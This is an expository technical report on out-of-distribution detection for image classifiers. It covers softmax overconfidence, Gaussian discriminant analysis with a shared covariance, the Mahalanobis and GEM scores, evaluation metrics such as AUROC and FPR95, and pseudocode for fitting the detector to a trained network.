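# Gaussian discriminant analysis with a shared covariance for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

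## The detection problem and two kinds of classifier

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a trained classifier is in use, inputs that its training did not cover. Take a neural network that sorts photographs into ten types of object, such as cats, ships and trucks. Given a photograph of a street sign, which is not one of the ten types, it still returns one of the ten labels, because it has no other output, and it may give that label a probability of 99%. A detector is an extra computation that scores each input and rejects those that score too low. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector based on Gaussian discriminant analysis, an old statistical method. It describes each known class as a Gaussian cloud of points inside the network, gives all the clouds the same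 shape, and scores a new input higher the closer it is to the nearest cloud.

### Features, logits and softmax

An image classifier is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The output of the last layer before the class scores is the feature vector, written $z$. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, examine a network, SwinV2-B, whose feature vector has 1,024 entries. From $z$ the final layer computes one unnormalised score per class, the logit $a_c = w_c^\top z + b_c$, where training has set the weights $w_c$ and the offset $b_c$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

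$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(a_c)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}$$

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes for every input, including street signs, and depend only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 12, 7 and 7 give the first class a probability of 98.7%, and so do logits of 2, −3 and −3. The softmax therefore discards any information about the input that the overall height of the logits might carry. A high probability means that one known class fits much better than the others, and a street sign can meet that condition by looking more like a truck than like a frog. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for plant diseases, describes the softmax as a zero-sum competition between classes and compares it with a network that has a separate yes-or-no output for each class.

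The exponential function worsens the problem by turning a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random Gaussian noise an average top probability of 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's softmax confidence can approach 1 as inputs move away from the training data. The ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. A network built with it divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, then $\alpha x$ eventually stays within one region,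 where the gap between the top logit and the rest grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the top softmax probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every $x$, under the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear part in a region. Pixel values have an upper bound, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but it shows that softmax confidence does not have to fall as inputs become less like the training data.

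### Discriminative and generative classifiers

The softmax network is a discriminative model: it learns $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of a class given the input, and nothing about how common such inputs are. A generative model learns $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of inputs within each class, together with a prior $p(c)$, the share of inputs that belong to the class. Bayes' rule then yields the class probabilities:

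$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)\,p(j)}$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule is $p(x)$, the density of the input under all the known classes taken together. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and an input has density 0.5 under one and 0.005 under the other. Bayes' rule gives the first class a probability of 99%. If a second input has densities 100,000 times smaller under both classes, the first class still gets 99%, because the common factor cancels. A discriminative classifier computes only the 99%, but a generative classifier also computes the density and can reject the second input because its density is so low.

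The advantage holds only if the density estimate is good, which has been difficult to achieve for images. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which densities from deep generative models were unreliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues keep the trained softmax network unchanged and fit the generative model to its feature vectors instead of to pixels, using $p(z \mid c)$ in place of $p(x \mid c)$. This leads to the Mahalanobis score.

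### In-distribution, near-OOD and far-OOD

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. In tests, researchers mostly use labels to decide which inputs are OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely cited benchmark for detectors, uses the example of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in the ten classes named above. A photograph of an apple or a mountain is OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because neither is among its labels. A blurred photograph of a dog is still ID, because the classifier should recognise the dog despite the blur.

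Under that last convention, a detector makes a mistake when it rejects a blurred image of a dog, although an operator who wants to know about a dirty camera lens might call that a success. Most tests avoid the issue by using only clean ID images. When Zhang and colleagues added altered images of known classes to the ID set, every detector they tried had serious trouble.

Some OOD inputs are much harder to detect than others. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) gives the usual pair of examples for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with 60,000 images in 100 other classes, including mammals, fish, flowers, trees and vehicles. CIFAR-10 images are near-OOD for this network because they are also small photographs of animals and vehicles, but from classes it has no label for. SVHN images, which are digits cropped from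 photographs of house numbers, are far-OOD both for this network and for one trained on CIFAR-10. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines several detectors, describes near-OOD inputs as belonging to new classes but otherwise resembling the training images, and far-OOD inputs as differing in both class and appearance.

The line between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs is partly a matter of convention. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues draw it by content, counting CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (another set of object photographs) as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same groups. Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that were not OOD because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes, too many to judge clearly what resembles them, so there they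 grouped the OOD collections by how hard they were for existing detectors to detect. Near-OOD inputs on ImageNet are therefore harder to detect by definition.

### AUROC and FPR95

A detector gives each input a score and accepts the input if its score is above a threshold. In this report, a higher score means the input is more like the training data. ID is the positive class, so a true positive is an ID input that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an OOD input that it accepts.

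Suppose five ID inputs score 10, 9, 7, 6 and 4, and five OOD inputs score 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1. Lowering the threshold lets in more of both:

| Accept scores of at least | ID accepted | OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 6 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the accepted share of ID inputs against the accepted share of OOD inputs, and AUROC is the area under it. Here the area is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.84, or 84%. AUROC is also the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so it is easier to count pairs. The ID inputs at 10 and 9 each score higher than all five OOD inputs, those at 7 and 6 each score higher than four, and the one at 4 scores higher than three. The ID input therefore scores higher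 in 21 of the 25 pairs, or 84%. Chance level is 50%. Fort and colleagues tried to tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images by eye and estimated their own AUROC at about 96%, though they don't claim this is the best a person can do.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts at least 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. In the toy list, accepting four of the five ID inputs gives only 80%, so the threshold must drop to 4 to accept all five. The OOD inputs at 8 and 5 are then accepted too, and FPR95 is two out of five, or 40%. Older papers, including the one by Lee and colleagues, report the true-negative rate at 95% true-positive rate. This is the share of OOD inputs rejected at the same threshold, or 100% minus FPR95, which is 60% in the toy list.

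A few bad scores can affect the two measures very differently. If the weakest ID input scored 0 instead of 4, AUROC would fall to 72%, but FPR95 would rise to 100%, because the threshold would have to be low enough to accept every input. In a real test set of 10,000 ID images, 500 can fall below the threshold, so no single image could change FPR95 this much, but FPR95 still depends on the lowest ID scores far more than AUROC does.

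Published FPR95 values depend on which class is called positive. AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, stays the same if one calls OOD the positive class and reverses the sign of the scores. Zhang and colleagues define OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the toy list, that would mean rejecting every score up to 8, including three of the five ID inputs, which gives 60% instead of the 40% under the definition used here. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs raises about 500 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones, however good the AUROC.

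### Four scores computed from the logits

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability that the network gives its top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced it as a baseline in the paper that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They knew that individual probabilities are misleading, but found that OOD inputs still tend to receive lower ones than ID inputs do. For example, the digit classifier gave the Gaussian noise 91%, but real digits scored higher still, and the MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 90%.

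The maximum logit is the largest $a_c$, taken before the softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes. With that many classes, an ordinary ID photograph may get a low MSP because several similar classes share the probability.

The energy score combines all the logits. Energy is defined as $E(x) = -\log \sum_j \exp(a_j)$, and detectors use $-E(x)$ so that higher values mean ID. For the two sets of logits above that had the same softmax output, $-E$ is 12.01 and 2.01. Liu and colleagues show how the MSP loses this difference through the identity

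$$\log \text{MSP} = \max_c a_c + E(x)$$

On ID inputs the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two terms partly offset each other in the sum. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, while their negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11. They also argue that energy is aligned with the density of the inputs. That claim needs some care, because adding the same amount to every logit of an input changes its energy but not the usual training loss. Training does not by itself fix the level that the energy score measures, so the case for the score depends mainly on how trained networks behave in practice.

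*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which adds two steps to the MSP. It first shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability, then divides all logits by a constant, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. When $T$ is as large as 1,000, as in one of the paper's main tests, the softmax is nearly flat, and the score approximately measures how far the top logit is above the average logit. The pixel shift helps because it tends to raise the score of ID images more than that of OOD images. Liang, Li and Srikant chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD collection, which is impossible when the OOD inputs are not known in advance.

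All four are post-hoc detectors, meaning they work on a trained network without retraining it. They are limited because they use only the logits, a few projections of $z$ learned to separate the known classes. A ten-class network with 1,024 features, for example, reduces those features to ten logits. The Mahalanobis score is also post-hoc, but it uses $z$ itself.

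## From shared-covariance Gaussians to a confidence score

Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA) models each class as a Gaussian and classifies by Bayes' rule. If every class has the same covariance matrix, the class probabilities are a softmax over linear logits, which is also what the last layer of a neural network computes. Lee and colleagues based their detector on this match. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance always lead to a softmax, but a softmax can also come from classes that are not Gaussian.

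### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

Suppose the feature vector $z$ has $d$ entries. Class $c$ has prior $p(c)$ and mean $\mu_c$, and all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$, a $d \times d$ matrix with the variances of the features on its diagonal and the covariances between them elsewhere. The density of class $c$ is

$$\mathcal{N}(z; \mu_c, \Sigma) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d |\Sigma|}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} D_c^2(z)\right), \qquad D_c^2(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

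where $D_c(z)$ is the Mahalanobis distance from $z$ to the class mean. The factor in front of the exponential is the same for every class, so it drops out of Bayes' rule:

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{p(c) \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} D_c^2(z)\right)}{\sum_j p(j) \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} D_j^2(z)\right)}$$

Multiplying out the squared distance gives three terms:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} D_c^2(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2} z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z + \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - \tfrac{1}{2} \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

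Only $-\tfrac{1}{2} z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$ is quadratic in $z$, and it does not depend on the class. Its exponential therefore multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, and it cancels. The rest is a softmax over the logits $a_c = w_c^\top z + b_c$, with

$$w_c = \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2} \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c + \log p(c)$$

The prior affects only the bias. Doubling the prior of one class relative to the others raises its logit by log 2, or about 0.69, for every $z$. Statisticians call this classifier linear discriminant analysis because the boundary between any two classes is where two linear functions are equal.

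The cancellation needs the shared covariance. If class $c$ has its own matrix $\Sigma_c$, its log-posterior contains $-\tfrac{1}{2} \log |\Sigma_c| - \tfrac{1}{2} z^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} z$, which differs between classes and so does not cancel. The boundaries are then quadratic, and the method becomes quadratic discriminant analysis. For example, with a single feature and two equally common classes, both with mean 0 but with variances 1 and 4, the narrow class is more probable between −1.36 and 1.36, and the wide class is more probable outside that interval. A softmax over linear logits cannot reproduce these two boundary points, because with two classes and one feature it has at most one.

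### Why a softmax does not imply Gaussian classes

The derivation goes from Gaussian features to a softmax, but the detector requires the reverse inference, from a trained network's softmax to Gaussian features. Lee and colleagues write only that the features of a softmax network "might" follow class-conditional Gaussians. *CAFA* (2022), which adapts trained networks to new conditions at test time, repeats the derivation as theoretical support for Gaussian features, but it also says only that they "may" be Gaussian.

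Lecture notes from Stanford's machine-learning course, Stanford CS229, have a simple counterexample with Poisson distributions, which describe counts of random events. Let $x$ be a count with average $\lambda_1$ in one class and $\lambda_0$ in the other. The log of the ratio of the two class probabilities is

$$\log \frac{p(1 \mid x)}{p(0 \mid x)} = x \log \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0) + \log \frac{p(1)}{p(0)}$$

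This is linear in $x$, so the posterior is a two-class softmax. But the counts are non-negative integers whose variance equals their mean, so the two classes are not Gaussian and do not share a variance.

More generally, the same posterior arises whenever the class densities have the form

$$p(z \mid c) = h(z) \exp\left(w_c^\top z - A_c\right)$$

where $A_c$ is a constant that makes the density integrate to one and $h(z)$ is a non-negative function common to all classes. Bayes' rule cancels $h(z)$ whatever it is. Distributions of this form make up an exponential family, and the shared-covariance Gaussians are the members with $h(z)$ proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2} z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z)$. Banerjee, in *An Analysis of Logistic Models*, establishes an exact connection between logistic models and generative models built from exponential families. *Estimation of Non-Normalized Mixture Models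 and Clustering Using Deep Representation* (2018) likewise interprets a trained softmax network as an implicit exponential family, with no commitment to Gaussians. Features that come straight out of a ReLU, for instance, are never negative. Their $h(z)$ must be zero wherever an entry of $z$ is negative, which no Gaussian allows.

Even if the features are Gaussian, the softmax doesn't determine their covariance. For any trained last layer with weights $w_c$ and biases $b_c$, and any valid covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Gaussian classes with means $\mu_c = \Sigma w_c$ and priors proportional to $\exp(b_c + \tfrac{1}{2} w_c^\top \Sigma w_c)$ have exactly the trained softmax as their posterior. Every choice of $\Sigma$ fits the classifier equally well but gives different distances, so the covariance has to be estimated from the features of the training data.

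*Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026), which extends linear discriminant analysis to other exponential families, points out that fitting Gaussians to classes that are not Gaussian makes the probabilities miscalibrated. In the Poisson example, with means of 2 and 8 and equal priors, a count of 5 has a 72% probability of belonging to the class with mean 8. Two Gaussians with those means and the pooled variance of 5 put it at 50%. The mismatch also distorts the distances. A rule that rejects any count outside the central 95% of both Gaussians rejects only counts of 13 and above, which make up 6.4% of the class with mean 8 and almost none of the class with mean 2.

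Lee and colleagues found some experimental support for their assumption. Assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as the original softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is good evidence that the class means and shared covariance capture the differences between classes, but weak evidence for the density, because accuracy depends only on which class is nearest, and multiplying every class density by a common factor $h(z)$ doesn't change that.

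*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) argues that a shared covariance conflicts with how a softmax layer works. The layer compares inputs by inner products, so the decision depends largely on the angle of $z$, and each class tends to stretch outwards from the origin in its own direction, which gives the classes different covariances. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) found differing class covariances even in a very simple network and gave each class its own matrix. *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) changes the training instead, so its detector is no longer post-hoc. It adds a Kullback-Leibler divergence penalty that pushes the features of each class towards a Gaussian, on the grounds that ordinary training does not guarantee one.

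### The Mahalanobis score and whitening

The confidence score of Lee and colleagues is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(z) = \max_c \left[-(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)\right]$$

Under a shared covariance, the log-density of class $c$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2} D_c^2(z)$ plus a constant shared by all classes. Ranking inputs by $M(z)$ is therefore the same as ranking them by their highest density under any single class. With separate covariances, the constants would differ between classes, and the nearest class might not have the highest density.

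The inverse covariance in the formula is easiest to understand as a change of coordinates to $u = \Sigma^{-1/2} z$. In these coordinates, the features within each class are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the Mahalanobis distance is the straight-line distance between $u$ and the transformed class mean. This step is called whitening, or sphering in the scikit-learn documentation page *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*. If the original features are already uncorrelated within each class, whitening only divides each one by its standard deviation.

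With correlated features it also has to take account of direction. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from a class mean at the origin by ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 20, because one feature rising while the other falls is rare in this class. Kamoi and Kobayashi write the general case as

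$$D_c^2(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the offset of $z$ from the class mean along the $i$-th eigenvector of $\Sigma$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance within classes along it. In the correlated pair the variances are 1.9 and 0.1. A small movement in a direction where the training data hardly vary can outweigh a large one where they vary a lot.

After whitening, the means of $C$ classes lie in a flat subspace of at most $C-1$ dimensions. According to the scikit-learn documentation, moving at right angles to this subspace changes the squared distance to every class mean by the same amount, so it cannot change which class is nearest. In a ten-class network with 512 features, at most nine whitened directions therefore affect the GDA posterior, while the other 503 or more affect only the distances to the class means.

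Ranking inputs by $M(z)$ does not require Gaussian class densities. If the densities were another decreasing function of $D_c^2(z)$, with the function and $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, the class with the nearest mean would still have the highest density, and $M(z)$ would rank inputs in the same order. Heavier tails would make large distances more common, so any threshold taken from Gaussian theory would need to change.

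### Four points and two classes

A small example separates the two quantities. Two equally common classes have means (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and the shared covariance diag(1, 0.25), so the standard deviations are 1 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. The formulas above give weights of (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and equal biases. The difference between the logits is $4z_1$, and the posterior of the class on the right is

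$$p(\text{right} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-4 z_1)}$$

The second feature does not affect the posterior because both classes have the same mean and spread in it. It does affect the distance, where dividing by its small variance multiplies its square by 4.

For a Gaussian with two features, the squared distance from a point to its own class mean follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so 95% of points fall below 5.99. The score uses the nearest class mean, which may be closer than the point's own, so a cut-off at 5.99 accepts at least 95% of in-distribution points.

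| Feature vector | Top posterior | Squared distance to nearest mean | Decision at 5.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.9997 | 0 | accept |
| (2, 3) | 0.9997 | 36 | reject |
| (10, 0) | almost 1 | 64 | reject |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | accept |

The point (2, 0) is the centre of a class, so it scores well on both measures. The point (2, 3) has the same posterior, although it lies six standard deviations from the nearest mean. Under the fitted Gaussian, a point of that class would land at least this far out about once in 66 million draws. The point (10, 0) is eight standard deviations away and has the highest posterior in the table, because moving right makes the left class even less plausible relative to the right class.

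The label is uncertain at (0, 0), where the larger class posterior is 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes. The input is still ordinary, since 13.5% of each class lies at least as far from its own mean. A detector that ranks inputs by their larger posterior would reject (0, 0) first and (10, 0) last.

These results follow because Bayes' rule divides by $p(z)$. This removes the density from the posterior, and no processing of the posterior can recover it.

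Changing the shared covariance can change which inputs count as unfamiliar without changing the classifier. If the variance of the second feature rises from 0.25 to 25, the weights and biases stay the same because both means are zero in that feature. But the squared distance of (2, 3) falls from 36 to 0.36, so the point now counts as typical.

### The mixture density and the GEM score

The Mahalanobis score uses only the nearest class, while the density $p(z)$ adds up all of them. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, propose a score based on the full sum, which they call GEM, for Gaussian mixture based energy measurement. With equal priors it is

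$$\text{GEM}(z) = \log \sum_c \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} D_c^2(z)\right)$$

This equals $\log p(z)$ up to a constant, so a threshold on GEM is a threshold on the density of the fitted model. If the priors are unequal, each term in the sum is weighted by $p(c)$. The factor of one half matters in the sum because it changes how much the more distant classes contribute. Lee and colleagues omit it from $M(z)$, which is fine because rescaling a maximum does not change the ranking.

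Morteza and Li prove that the sum is never far from its largest term:

$$\max_c \left[-\tfrac{1}{2} D_c^2(z)\right] \;\le\; \text{GEM}(z) \;\le\; \max_c \left[-\tfrac{1}{2} D_c^2(z)\right] + \log C$$

The exact gap follows from the posterior formula. With equal priors,

$$\text{GEM}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2} M(z) - \log \max_c p(c \mid z)$$

where $p(c \mid z)$ is the GDA posterior. The two scores agree when one class has nearly all the probability and differ when $z$ lies between classes. In the example above, (0, 0) and (4, 0) both have a squared distance of 4 to the nearest mean, so their Mahalanobis scores are equal. GEM puts (0, 0) higher by log 2, since both classes contribute there and the total density is twice as high. The largest possible gap, $\log C$, is 4.6 for 100 classes, and it requires a point equally far from all 100 means.

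This explains why the two scores perform almost identically. Morteza and Li compared them on a WideResNet, a type of image classifier, with six OOD collections. Their figures for the Mahalanobis score and the other existing detectors come from Liu and colleagues, who introduced the energy score. FPR95 was 37.21% for GEM and 36.96% for the Mahalanobis score with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and 57.03% and 57.01% with CIFAR-100. The AUROCs differed by at most 0.03 percentage points. GEM's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 16.57 points lower than the energy score's, a gain that Morteza and Li emphasise, but the Mahalanobis score achieved almost the same gain. The gain must come from the Gaussian distances, since summing over the classes made no practical difference.

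Unequal priors can make the scores differ more. Suppose the two classes in the example have priors of 0.99 and 0.01. The weighted GEM score is −4.57 at the centre of the rare class, slightly below the −4.51 at a point three standard deviations to the outer side of the common class. This ordering matches the density, but it would be a poor rule for a detector that must not reject a rare disease merely for being rare. The Mahalanobis score gives every class centre the same value, which is often better for this purpose even though the score is not the density.

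### What the energy score misses in this model

GEM has the same log-sum-exp form as the energy score from the previous section. The difference is that the energy score uses the network's linear logits, from which the quadratic term has already cancelled. For shared-covariance Gaussians the two are related by

$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2} z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z + \log \sum_c \exp(a_c) + \text{constant}$$

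Morteza and Li use this case to show that the energy score need not follow the density. The four points make the size of the discrepancy visible (the equal priors would lower the energy score by the same 0.69 everywhere, so the table omits them):

| Feature vector | Half the Mahalanobis score | GEM | Energy score from linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| (2, 3) | −18 | −18.00 | 2.00 |
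| (10, 0) | −32 | −32.00 | 18.00 |
| (0, 0) | −2 | −1.31 | −1.31 |

By the energy score, (10, 0) is by far the most familiar of the four points. Adding the same function of $z$ to every logit would not change the posterior, but a linear last layer can only add a linear function, which cannot make up for the missing quadratic term.

Whether this matters for a real network depends on where OOD inputs land among its features. In the comparison by Morteza and Li, the energy score did worse than GEM on CIFAR-100, with an FPR95 of 73.60%, but better on CIFAR-10, with 33.01%. An OOD input whose features lie close to the origin has small logits, so the energy score can detect it even though the score does not account for the density. The toy example shows that the energy score can fail badly, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

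### Why high density is an imperfect standard

Morteza and Li call a detector ideal if it accepts exactly the inputs whose density under the ID distribution exceeds a threshold, and they prove that GEM meets this definition when the Gaussian model is correct. The definition does not involve the distribution of OOD inputs. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that no single statistic is best against every alternative of interest in tests of single inputs.

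In high dimensions, practically no ID input lies near its class mean, even though the mean has the highest density and the best possible Mahalanobis score. With 512 Gaussian features, for example, the squared distance from an ID input to its class mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32, so almost every ID input lies in a shell at roughly that squared distance. An OOD input with a squared distance of 50 would be extremely unusual, yet it would get a better score than any real ID input.

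Bergamin and colleagues deal with this by combining two tests. One is Rao's score test, a classical test of whether a model's parameters fit a new observation. For the mean of a Gaussian with known covariance, its statistic is exactly the squared Mahalanobis distance. The other is a typicality test, which checks whether the input's log-likelihood is close to its usual value and so rejects inputs that are too near the mean as well as those too far away. They tested the pair on deep generative models, so their results do not show how much a two-sided test would improve a detector that uses classifier features.

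Morteza and Li's simulations show that ordinary OOD inputs also become harder to detect as dimension increases. They placed the class means at distance 10 from the origin in mutually perpendicular directions, drew OOD points from a Gaussian centred on the origin, and gave both ID and OOD data a variance of 1 in each direction. GEM's FPR95 rose as the number of dimensions grew from 100 to 1,000. Whatever the dimension, an OOD point's squared distance to any given class mean is on average 100 greater than an ID point's squared distance to its own class mean. But the standard deviation of the ID squared distances grows from 14 to 45, so the ID and OOD distances overlap more.

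FPR95 also rose as the number of classes increased from 10 to 100, because an OOD point then has more class means it could happen to lie near. In this set-up, an OOD point's distance to the nearest mean exceeds the ID distance by an average of 100 with one class, about 69 with ten and 50 with a hundred. Real OOD features may have a different covariance from the ID classes, so these figures show a tendency and cannot predict an actual network's error rate.

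### Confidence far from the training data

The point (10, 0) illustrates in two dimensions the theorem of Hein and colleagues from the previous section, that scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network drives its top softmax probability to 1. Multiplying (2, 3) by $\alpha$ makes the logit difference $8\alpha$, so the posterior rises towards 1 as $\alpha$ grows. An exception is (0, 3), whose two logits stay equal however far it is scaled, so the posterior remains 0.5.

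Changing the softmax temperature does not help. If the logits are divided by 1,000, the input has to move 1,000 times further to reach the same probability, but the probability still approaches 1. Hein and colleagues conclude that a method that uses only the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs as OOD.

They contrast this with a radial basis function network, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits become nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability near $1/K$. Their second theorem gives the distance at which this happens. The square of that distance grows only with the logarithm of the differences between the class weights. High confidence far from the data is therefore a property of certain classifiers, not of the softmax function itself.

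In GDA, high confidence far from the data comes from the thin tails of the Gaussian. At (10, 0) both class densities are tiny, but the left class's density is smaller by a factor of $e^{40}$. *A t-distribution based operator for enhancing out of distribution robustness* (2020) replaces the Gaussians with t-distributions, whose tails fall off as a power of the distance. *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality* (2022) makes a similar replacement and obtains a two-class posterior that returns to one half far from the data.

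With t-distributions of one degree of freedom in the four-point example, the top posterior at (10, 0) drops from almost 1 to 0.77, and at (100, 0) it is 0.53. The classifier is more cautious but still not a reliable detector. The top posterior remains 0.5 at (0, 0), so this ordinary point between the classes still gets a lower confidence score than the two distant points.

The Mahalanobis score avoids the problem that Hein and colleagues describe, as their own argument implies. Once a scaled input $\alpha x$ has reached its final region, its features are a linear function of $\alpha$ plus a constant. The gap between the top logit and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the logits are linear in the features, so the features must also move away in proportion to $\alpha$. The squared distance to every class mean then grows like $\alpha^2$, and the score falls below any threshold.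 The argument requires an invertible covariance and features from the layer that feeds the logits directly. It does not cover OOD photographs with ordinary pixel values, whose features may be close to a class mean.

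## Fitting the score to a trained network and setting the threshold

A Mahalanobis detector consists of one mean per class, one covariance matrix and a threshold. Fitting it requires no OOD examples. The means and the matrix come from a single pass over the training data, and the threshold comes from ID inputs that the network did not train on.

### The procedure

The first choice is which layer to compute the score from. Lee and colleagues combined scores from several layers, but Müller and Hein report that later work has moved to the last layer before the logits. The procedure below also uses that layer.

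The network must run in evaluation mode. This switches off dropout, which zeroes random activations during training, and makes batch normalisation use its stored averages. In training mode, an image's features could change from run to run and depend on the other images in the batch. Random cropping and other random augmentation should also be off, because they too could change the features from run to run.

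```
# 1. Extract the features
put the network in evaluation mode, with augmentation off
for each of the N training inputs x_i with label y_i:
    z_i = features(x_i)

# 2. Fit the Gaussians, in double precision
for each class c:
    mu_c = average of z_i over inputs with y_i = c
Sigma = (1/N) * sum over i of (z_i - mu_{y_i})(z_i - mu_{y_i})^T
Sigma = regularise(Sigma)            # if some eigenvalues are tiny
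L = cholesky(Sigma)                  # Sigma = L L^T
for each class c:
    m_c = solve(L, mu_c)             # whitened class mean

# 3. Score an input
function score(x):
    u = solve(L, features(x))        # whitened feature vector
    return -min over c of ||u - m_c||^2

# 4. Set the threshold
s = scores of n held-out ID inputs, lowest first
k = floor(0.05 * (n + 1))
T = k-th lowest score in s
accept x if score(x) >= T
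```

The Cholesky factor $L$ is a triangular matrix with $\Sigma = LL^\top$. Solving $Lu = z$ for $u$ whitens the features, up to a rotation that leaves distances unchanged, so the code doesn't need to compute $\Sigma^{-1}$.

Published implementations use different scales and signs. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis* omits the division by $N$ and returns half the squared distance. AWS Fortuna's *Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.mahalanobis* divides by $N$ and returns the whole squared distance. With 50,000 training images, PyTorch-OOD's score is therefore 100,000 times smaller than Fortuna's. In both libraries a higher score means more OOD, the reverse of the sign used here. These differences don't affect the ranking of inputs, but a threshold set for one library can't be used directly in the other.

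### One covariance matrix for all classes

A symmetric $d \times d$ covariance matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries. With 1,024 features, one shared matrix has 524,800, and separate matrices for 1,000 classes have about 525 million in total. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images across 1,000 classes, so each separate matrix would have to be estimated from roughly 1,300 feature vectors.

The covariance of $n$ vectors around their own mean has rank at most $n-1$, so 1,300 images are just enough to make a matrix of this size invertible, but far too few to estimate it accurately. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of the estimated matrix would range from about 0.013 to 3.6, according to the Marchenko-Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices. In the worst direction, the inverse would overstate the squared distance by a factor of almost 80. Estimating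 one matrix from all 1.28 million images narrows the range to between 0.94 and 1.06.

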